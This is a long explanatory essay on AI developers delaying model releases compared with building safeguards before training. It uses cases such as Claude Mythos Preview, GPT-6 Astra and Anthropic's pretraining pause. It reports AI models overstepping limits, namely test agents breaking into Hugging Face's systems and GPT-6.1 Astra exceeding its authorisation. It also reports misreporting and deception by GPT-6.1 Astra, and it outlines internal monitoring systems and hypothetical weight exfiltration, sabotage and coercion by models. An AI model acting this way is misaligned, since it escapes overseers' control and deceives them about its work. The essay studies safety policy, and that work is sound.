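# Holding back an AI model instead of building its safeguards in advance

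## What holding a model back means, and when it has been done

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains an AI model on very large amounts of text and practice tasks. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called the model weights, until it performs well. The developer doesn't choose the resulting abilities one at a time, and often learns what they are only by testing the model afterwards. Some of these abilities can do harm, since a model that can find flaws in a web browser for the engineers who maintain it can also find them for a criminal.

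A developer that foresees a model's risks can build safeguards, meaning measures that reduce those risks, in advance. Or it can train the model, measure what it can do, and keep it from the public until the safeguards are ready. This delay is called a hold. During a hold, the developer temporarily keeps a trained model from general release, which means making it available to any customer or publishing its weights. OpenAI did this with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Between April and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed two more holds each, during a debate about whether AI developers were building models faster than safeguards.

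### The stages of a model's life, and the safeguards each one needs

A thief can steal a model as early as training, the first stage. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters. Weights from the first days of a training run are worth little, but a long run leaves a series of saved copies, called checkpoints, and the later ones are valuable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, lists encrypting checkpoints among the steps it took to secure the model's development. A developer has to secure the weights from the time they are worth stealing, and keep them secure at every later stage unless it publishes them.

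Some safeguards are part of training, so a developer that waits for test results can no longer use them on that model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, groups the common safeguards into those that limit a model's knowledge, train it to behave well, detect and block misuse, control who has access, and help outside defenders. The simplest way to limit a model's knowledge is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which has to happen before the model is trained on it. Researchers have tried to remove knowledge afterwards ("unlearning"), but a little further training on a small dataset may bring it back. It is debatable how much a developer loses by being too late to filter. The Forum describes filtering as leaky, since a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt and a model can combine harmless-looking parts into a dangerous ability. Filtering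 out all material that has both harmful and legitimate uses would also ruin the model for medicine and computer security.

Later in training, the model practises tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Many of these tasks involve using tools, for example to run code or open network connections. The model can therefore take unauthorised actions before its training is finished, so somebody has to monitor it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on models used by its own staff and on the leading training runs, and had left out some other work with tools.

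The monitoring starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity and check every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which search the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under those targets, an hour can pass between detection and the pause. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, a large expense for a model that does not yet bring in revenue.

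Testing overlaps with training, because developers test snapshots of the model along the way, and it is riskier than it sounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it held back that April, mentions a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Such versions let testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangerous abilities, so a few outsiders handle a model well before any release. Tests can also go wrong. In the summer of 2026, during a test of hacking skill that involved no customers, OpenAI's agents (models working through long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

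Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model. A coding model inside an AI company works on the company's own code and infrastructure, where a mistake can do real damage. Monitoring has to be in place on the first day, and some check of the model's behaviour ought to come before that. Anthropic arranged a 24-hour review of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before it let staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview. It had not done this for any previous model. OpenAI also put Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

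The developer may then make a limited release, giving the model only to chosen outside partners. Mythos Preview is the best-known case. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, under terms that restrict its use to cybersecurity. The aim is to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Protection against misuse has to start at this stage, because people outside the company can now send the model requests. Much of that protection comes from the choice of partners, which is a weaker arrangement than it looks, since unauthorised users did gain access to Mythos Preview.

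After a general release, the developer no longer chooses who can use the model. Anyone with a payment card can try to get harmful help, and can try again after each refusal. Developers usually respond by combining several safeguards, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes them for Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs called misuse classifiers detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Staff also review past use for abuse and shut it down. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

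Nearly all of this depends on the model running on the developer's computers. When the developer publishes the weights instead (an open-weight model), anyone who downloads them can leave out the classifiers and may be able to undo the model's trained refusals. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which training on a few dozen harmful examples was sometimes enough to do this. The developer also can't take back a published model, so it has to fix any problems in an open-weight model before ending the hold.

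A hold postpones general release, and sometimes limited release, but no earlier stage. OpenAI says a model like Astra could cause severe harm through hacking if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised actions of its own. It says the second danger applies to internal development as much as to outside use. Withholding a model from the public keeps it from most malicious users, but does not reduce the risk of unauthorised actions during internal development or, by itself, prevent theft of the weights.

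Developers have also interrupted the earlier stages, and news reports tend to confuse these interruptions with holds. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. These were pauses in making a model, which can happen while existing models stay on sale. Similarly, a developer can hold a model back while training continues.

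### The main holds, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but at first published only a small version, citing worries about malicious use. It released larger versions in stages and the full model on 5 November. In *Claude Mythos*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the delay to general precaution, since OpenAI did not know what it had or how text on demand would affect the world. He says that the model was harmless in hindsight but that the concern was reasonable at the time.

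By contrast, Anthropic had test results to support its decision to hold Mythos Preview back. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026 and found that it could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, if broadly available, could speed up attacks as well as defence. For the six weeks before Project Glasswing opened, Anthropic used the model internally and gave no one else access except the outside testers.

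No rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of if-then commitments to hold back any model with a specified capability until specified safeguards are in place, but the company said its decision did not stem from that policy. thezvi found it alarming that the policy had not covered the danger, and somewhat reassuring that Anthropic held the model back anyway.

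The end of the Mythos Preview hold is harder to date than its beginning. In June 2026 Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with a new model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for partners. Some sources put the hold at about two months, counting from the limited release in April to the release of Fable 5, and others at about three and a half, counting from the first internal use. A strict reader could say that the hold never ended, because the model released for general use was a different one. Anthropic had suggested this in April, when it wrote of learning from Mythos Preview while it developed the next generation of general-access models and their safeguards.

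GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case, though its dates also need some care. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's set of if-then commitments. A model is at that level if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

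On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and disclosed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks". It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not named a release date in August, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the delay postponed the release. At first, OpenAI gave access for advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers.

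OpenAI's next hold had a different cause. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version, in October. On Monday 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, in Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

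The press accounts differ in tone. Gangwar relays reports that the model tried to deceive researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Both could be true, but the first sounds much worse. The accounts also differ on whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled the model, which was settled on 17 November when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

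On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed the latest hold in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. He gave no start or end date in that passage.

Several reports say, or seem to say, that the pause lasts six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to the release of the latest model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, distinguishes a pause in general releases from a six-week delay in the early training of Anthropic's next model, from November to January. The CNN version is more convincing because the passage Johnson quotes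 ties the release pause to the state of the classifiers and doesn't mention a number of weeks.

Two other measures in the same essay apply before release and restrict the developer's own use of a model, which an ordinary hold does not. Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited the model's use while strengthening monitoring. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones.

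| Model | Start | End | Length | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | Nearly nine months | Worry about malicious use | OpenAI published larger versions in steps, then the full model |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal use from 24 February 2026; limited release on 7 April | June 2026, if the release of Fable 5 counts as the end | About two months from April, or three and a half from February | Ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws | Partners used it through Project Glasswing; a new model followed as Fable 5 (general) and Mythos 5 (partners) |
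| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 August 2026, the first announcement | 3 September 2026 | Just under four weeks | Critical cyber capability, first suspected and then confirmed | General release, with advanced cyber work for a few testers at first |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | 28 September 2026 | None; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Seven weeks until the successor | Model did not reliably stay within its authorisation or report its work well | OpenAI dropped this version and released the next |
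| New frontier models (Anthropic) | Before 30 November 2026, the date of disclosure | Open at disclosure | Not known | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Anthropic pushed back some launches |

A hold is usually described as a finished model waiting while engineers complete the safeguards around it. That description fits GPT-6 Astra well and probably fits Anthropic's November pause, but it fits the other holds less well. OpenAI spent much of the GPT-2 hold finding out whether the model was dangerous. Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra were each replaced by a successor, and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behavior, which a better misuse classifier would not have fixed.

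Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that control of AI depends partly on developers being "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Most people in the debate would accept this, but they disagree about whether holding a model back is enough and what should happen before and during the wait.

Those who favour waiting think a developer should train the model, measure its abilities, and withhold it from general release until the safeguards those abilities require are working. Some critics reply that safeguards must be ready before training begins, because theft and unauthorised action become possible long before release. Others object to delaying only the public release, because the developer keeps using the model and pulls ahead of everyone else, while the public can neither benefit from the model nor see what it can do.

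## The case for holding a finished model until its safeguards are ready

The case for waiting starts from the if-then commitment, a kind of promise that several AI companies have made. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay releasing the model, or developing it further, if these mitigations, or safeguards, need more time.

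### Tripwires, and what delay adds

Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. His main example is the ability to coach someone through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions "should not deploy or even store" the model until it can.

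A promise to delay a model until its safeguards are ready is workable because it doesn't depend on finishing them on time, which nobody can guarantee. In 2024, users could trick most models into ignoring their training to refuse harmful requests, and Karnofsky wrote that no one knew when researchers would solve the problem. A developer that promised only to have safeguards ready would break its word whenever the research ran late, but one that also promised to delay could keep its word by holding the model back. People who disagree about AI can also accept the same terms. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon expect the promise to produce safeguards soon, while sceptics expect it to require little more than some testing.

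Tests have to show that a model is approaching a tripwire before it gets there. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests each time a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The company aimed to set the warning threshold early enough to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) added the idea of a limit eval, the hardest test that anyone could practically run. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model passes, he thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the capability.

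The same paper proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programmes. The other four are much cheaper mass persuasion, a large boost to a state's hacking operations, much faster discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws, and the automation of AI research.

Karnofsky wants developers to use if-then commitments to plan ahead. A company that expects a tripwire capability in a certain number of years can work out which safeguards it will need by then and hire people to build them. He reserves these commitments for safeguards that are very costly or "take a lot of advance preparation", since a developer can add a quick and cheap one as soon as a risk seems plausible. In his weapons example, a developer that can't yet protect the model would probably have to pause development, not just delay release, at the first warning signs.

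A stronger claim is that delay can replace advance planning. On this view, a developer can build whatever safeguards the model needs during the hold, so it needn't prepare for capabilities that may never appear. Some of Karnofsky's arguments support this claim, though he doesn't make it himself.

### The argument for waiting

The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody knows in advance which dangerous capabilities a model will have, or when they will appear.
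2. A developer can test a safeguard properly only on the model that it is meant to protect.
3. Work on safeguards for a capability that never appears, or appears in an unexpected form, may be wasted.
4. A developer can end a hold at any time, but it can't take back published weights.
5. A hold gives defenders time to prepare, if the developer lets them use the model first.

The conclusion is that a developer should measure the trained model before it builds the safeguards.

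*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the best support for the argument that uncertainty favors waiting. To manage the risk of AI-assisted weapons, Karnofsky says, one would want to know which weapons a model can help with, how much it helps, and which people it helps. Well-founded answers may be impossible until models that pose the risk exist. The history of Claude Mythos Preview partly supports this, since Anthropic's policy did not cover the hacking ability that led the company to hold the model back. But Karnofsky had already listed faster discovery and exploitation of software flaws as a risk in December 2024, so people could foresee the kind of danger, even if they could not foresee the date or the model.

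Karnofsky also draws a different lesson from the uncertainty. He wants companies to adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, because trying them out may be the fastest way to learn what works. Holding off until the science is settled could, he says, keep the science immature for too long. (He disclosed in the same article that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

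The premise about testing is stronger. Developers test safeguards by red teaming, in which a team tries to get dangerous help from the model despite the protections. The team can practice on an older model, but that model may not be able to produce the dangerous answers a filter is supposed to catch. A developer that waits to test the real model will still have to act on incomplete information, however. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

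Whether waiting saves money depends on how likely the model is to need the safeguard and how much a delay would cost. Suppose the safeguard costs *c* to build, the model has a probability *p* of needing it, and holding the model while engineers build it would cost *D*. Building in advance costs *c* either way. Waiting costs *c* + *D*, but only if the model needs the safeguard, so the expected cost is *p*(*c* + *D*). Waiting is cheaper on average when *pD* is less than (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when the expected cost of delay is less than the expected cost of building a safeguard the model doesn't need. In a hypothetical case, the safeguard costs $10 million and the delay costs $20 million. If the model has a one-in-four chance of needing the safeguard, waiting costs $7.5 million on average, compared with $10 million for building early. If the chance is one in two, waiting costs $15 million on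 average, so building early is cheaper.

Waiting therefore makes sense for an expensive safeguard against an unlikely danger, if engineers can build it quickly. It makes less sense for securing the weights, because *p* is close to one. As the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, many different threats call for strong security, so the work is unlikely to be wasted. The calculation also assumes that delay is the only downside of waiting. If a thief can steal the model during the hold, or the model can do damage inside the company, the harm from waiting is greater than *D*.

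The premise about reversibility is hard to dispute for open-weight models, since holding one back for too long only delays its release by some months. The premise is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw it or add restrictions, though some effects of the release last even then. xAI warns in its safety policy that outsiders can collect a model's written-out reasoning and use it to reproduce advanced abilities quickly, with far less computing power than the original needed.

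### What defenders did with the extra time

Project Glasswing is the main evidence that a limited release helps defenders. Anthropic said at the launch that abilities like those of its Mythos Preview model would soon spread, possibly to developers who were not committed to deploying them safely. It gave the model to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. By October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access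 for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the project's total at at least 129,000 verified flaws.

Outsiders can't check most of these figures because Anthropic, following normal practice, withholds the details of a flaw until users have had time to install a fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the withholding a big problem and denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. He may be right on the second point, but the model does seem to have been ahead at carrying out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

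Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it, and fixes have been slow in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms check many of the model's findings before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers, who then have to write a fix. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, reproduces some of the first public counts from the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

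| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Too few people are available to fix the flaws. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By convention, maintainers get about 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Only about two months passed between the launch of Glasswing and the general release of Fable 5, so an open-source project that heard from Anthropic after the launch had less than the usual time to make repairs before the release. This matters less if Fable 5's own safeguards work, but it weakens the idea that defenders had finished preparing.

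Some critics count even fewer repairs. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the detailed ledger behind Anthropic's dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported this as the number of repairs the project had produced. The project's total is higher, because the ledger covers only Anthropic's open-source work, and Mozilla alone repaired more flaws in one version of Firefox. The ledger also seems to lag behind the dashboard. When VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity compared them in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202, and Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice.

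The critics are more persuasive about the quality of the findings. Garrity compared flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck also found that attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. That could mean most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that they were fixed in time.

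Software companies as a whole are patching faster. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), compared with an average of around 100 a month the year before. Hackaday credits AI tools in general, so the share of the increase due to Glasswing is unknown. It also quotes the developers of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, who have seen several cases of a researcher independently finding a bug that an AI tool had already found. Attackers could presumably do the same, so a flaw left unrepaired for months may not stay secret.

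A forum post from 2026, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, proposes making early access routine. Vetted organisations would get each new model two or three months before the public and would report regularly on whether they thought it was safe. The post suggests watching for bug reports to fall back to a low rate, as a sign to developers that defenders are ready. Judging by the open-source figures, two or three months would often be too short.

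Glasswing supports the premise about defenders, but unevenly. Companies that could repair their own code gained a lot from a short hold, while volunteer projects gained less.

### How companies wrote delay into their rules

AI companies had written clauses about delay into their safety policies well before the holds of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes the earliest, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects later ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

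| Document | When the delay applies | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | The company can build stronger models faster than it can meet the safety rules for them | Training larger models, release, or both |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, beta version (2023) | Risk remains "high" or "critical" after safeguards | Release if "high"; further development as well if "critical" |
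| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | A model reaches a test threshold before its safeguards are ready | Release or development, unless extra measures are enough |
| Seoul commitments, sixteen companies (2024) | In the extreme, no safeguard can keep the risk below the company's limit | Both development and release |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | The required safeguards are missing | Release if misuse protection is missing; development of further capabilities if security is missing |
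| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Tests show that safeguards don't control a critical capability | Release |

By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of them and for halting development in eight. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, has the clearest rule because it matches the delay to the missing safeguard. Keeping customers away from the model helps if protection against misuse is missing, but if the company can't secure the weights, it has to stop making the model more capable.

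Some policies also provide for temporary measures. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if the company found a model's safeguards inadequate, it could block some answers or use a weaker model for risky subjects. If such measures weren't enough, it would withdraw a released model, and if it couldn't secure the weights, it would delete them.

These rules support Karnofsky's view more than the stronger claim. Most of the companies that wrote them were prepared to delay development as well as release, and several rules take effect before the danger arrives. OpenAI's beta framework required stronger security once the company forecast that a model would reach "high" risk, so the company would have to plan ahead to have that security in place in time.

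### What has to be true if delay replaces planning

A developer that relies on delay alone is making four assumptions about the period of the hold.

The case for holding a finished model assumes that its weights stay secure. A hold controls access only while the developer has the only copy, and METR notes that safeguards on a released model depend on the same condition. Good security takes a long time to build, so a developer that starts after testing the model will have a valuable model while its security is still weak.

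Internal use also has to be safe, since it can continue throughout the hold. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of any model with Critical capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release it, so those safeguards have to exist before the public hold begins.

The case for a hold depends on no other developer being about to release an equivalent model. If one does, people who want to misuse the ability can get it elsewhere, and continuing the hold only prevents misuse of the first developer's version. In May 2026, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. A hold can still give time for repairs, but only until the first comparable model comes out without adequate safeguards. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly developers finish their own safeguards.

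Finally, the developer has to stick to its decision while a finished product earns little or nothing. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thought regulation would eventually have to back them. He also accepted that early commitments might need an escape clause in case a competitor that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A company can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

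## The case for building safeguards before the model is trained

A developer that plans to hold a model back has to secure the weights and monitor internal use before the hold starts. Some critics conclude that it should have these safeguards ready before it trains the model. The fullest statement of this view is METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short article from January 2025. In it, METR criticised AI companies for building their safety policies around pre-release testing, and acknowledged that its own earlier work had the same focus.

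### Why a test before release can come too late

METR begins with ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials of medical devices before selling them, because these products mainly endanger their users. A car with bad brakes does no harm while it stays in the factory. Testing before release would work as well for AI models if most of the danger came from malicious users or from very wide use.

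A powerful model can endanger the public even if its developer only stores it or uses it internally. Thieves can take the weights, or research secrets that would help them build a similar model. Employees can misuse the model, and METR adds that society probably doesn't want a few people deciding in secret how to use such a system. The model can also pursue goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it, and these problems could start during training. A test just before release does little to prevent theft, and it can't undo anything that employees or the model did in the preceding months. In January 2025 these dangers were mostly hypothetical, though the Hugging Face incident has since made the danger of a model pursuing unintended goals more concrete.

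METR's strongest point is that decisions about who uses a model are easier to reverse than the decision to train it. A developer can cut off customers who misuse the model and stop internal use that looks dangerous. But stopping a training run doesn't delete the weights, and the risk of theft lasts as long as they exist.

Suppose thieves have a 1 percent chance each month of stealing a model's weights, and the model stays dangerous for two years. The chance that they succeed at some point is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 percent. Keeping the model from the public for the first three months doesn't change this figure, but security that halves the monthly chance lowers it to about 11 percent. Postponing the training run helps only if the developer uses the time to improve security.

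METR calls training "much less reversible" than release. This is more accurate than calling it irreversible, because a developer can delete the weights. But deletion doesn't help if a thief already has a copy, and the developer loses an expensive product. Anthropic told investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A company will probably find it easier to postpone a training run than to destroy the resulting model.

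The article also compares AI with research on dangerous pathogens and the development of nuclear technology, which both require strong security measures long before anyone puts the work to use. METR wants the same for models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. The comparison works well for theft, since in all three fields possession alone puts outsiders at risk. AI may even need stricter security, because inspectors can count nuclear material and notice that some is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place.

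The comparison is less useful for deciding when precautions should apply. A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it will handle, so it can choose its precautions before work begins, but an AI developer doesn't know what its next model will be able to do. A closer parallel is an experiment that alters a virus and might make it more dangerous. It is sensible to prepare such an experiment for the worst plausible result, and an AI developer could do the same, but only if it can say which results are plausible. The comparison therefore supports early security for AI only to the extent that developers can forecast what their models will be able to do.

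### What METR asks developers to do

METR wants developers to forecast the abilities of future models and to avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. They should test for dangerous abilities earlier, and at least before staff use a model widely. They should also secure the weights before developing more powerful models, and get better at monitoring what their models do internally. They should publish how they make these decisions and protect whistleblowers, so that outsiders can tell whether they follow their own rules.

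Building safeguards before training does not replace testing before release. METR calls such testing "likely a necessary measure" and agrees that it can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It objects that developers have neglected everything else. A developer could accept this argument, secure its systems before training, and still hold back the finished model until its misuse classifiers work.

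METR's survey of company policies found that companies typically plan tests during training as well as before and after release. But a test during training comes after the run has started, and some companies made new security depend on the results. In 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic planned to add protections before release if testing showed that a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons. The weights would already exist by then, protected by the older security.

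OpenAI's rules have a similar gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies the company's risk assessments to released models. It also applies them "in some cases internally", but only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. On that wording, the assessments don't cover theft of a model that OpenAI has trained but not released. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, but only for the most dangerous models.

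### Anthropic postpones a training run

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had done roughly what METR recommends by postponing its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, at least six weeks, from November to January. In an essay excerpted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The extra weeks were mainly for protecting the weights and improving the model's alignment. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if the work isn't good enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's pause in August came at a later stage of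 training and followed an incident.

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models). More than 100 others, including some senior leaders, were following. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the first group had moved indefinitely. Some of the security work began much earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, starting in April, and had blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

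Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar ones. It is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which Claude helps write. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called that number representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Mathur gives no breakdown by severity, so we can't tell from the number how exposed the weights were. The number does suggest that Anthropic trained its earlier models on systems with many undiscovered flaws, which supports METR's argument. But AI tools apparently helped find those flaws, so a developer that refused to train a capable model until its security was complete might lack the best tool for securing its systems.

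The alignment work includes measures that Anthropic couldn't add after training. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and the practice tasks it uses in reinforcement learning. Before it adopts a major new training method, it checks whether the method is safe and whether staff could still monitor the resulting model.

Smaller-scale internal research continued during the delay, according to Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model*. Nobody could steal the next model's weights during those weeks because they didn't exist, but thieves could still target the existing models or whatever researchers learned from the smaller experiments.

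Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. The one piece of supporting evidence is Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, which disclosed a pretraining delay of over a month on 26 October, more than a month before the essay, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches thinks this is the same delay and believes it was real, since false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. The filing gave protection against theft as the reason, so security was probably the main motive, with alignment added later or at least less important to investors.

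In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Amodei now wants a law that would require part of what METR asked for. As Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training if they found the risks unacceptable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports compulsory assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that companies can't game. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's SB 53 and a separate policy of its own. Independent audits would help, though someone would still have to decide what counts as good enough.

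### Preparing for abilities nobody has seen

The main objection to early safeguards is that forecasts may be wrong. Caputo (2025) says that "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the resources used in training, roughly predict what a training run will produce. He links this predictability to the years when developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs. Reinforcement learning has since become more important, so these laws probably cover less of what determines a model's abilities.

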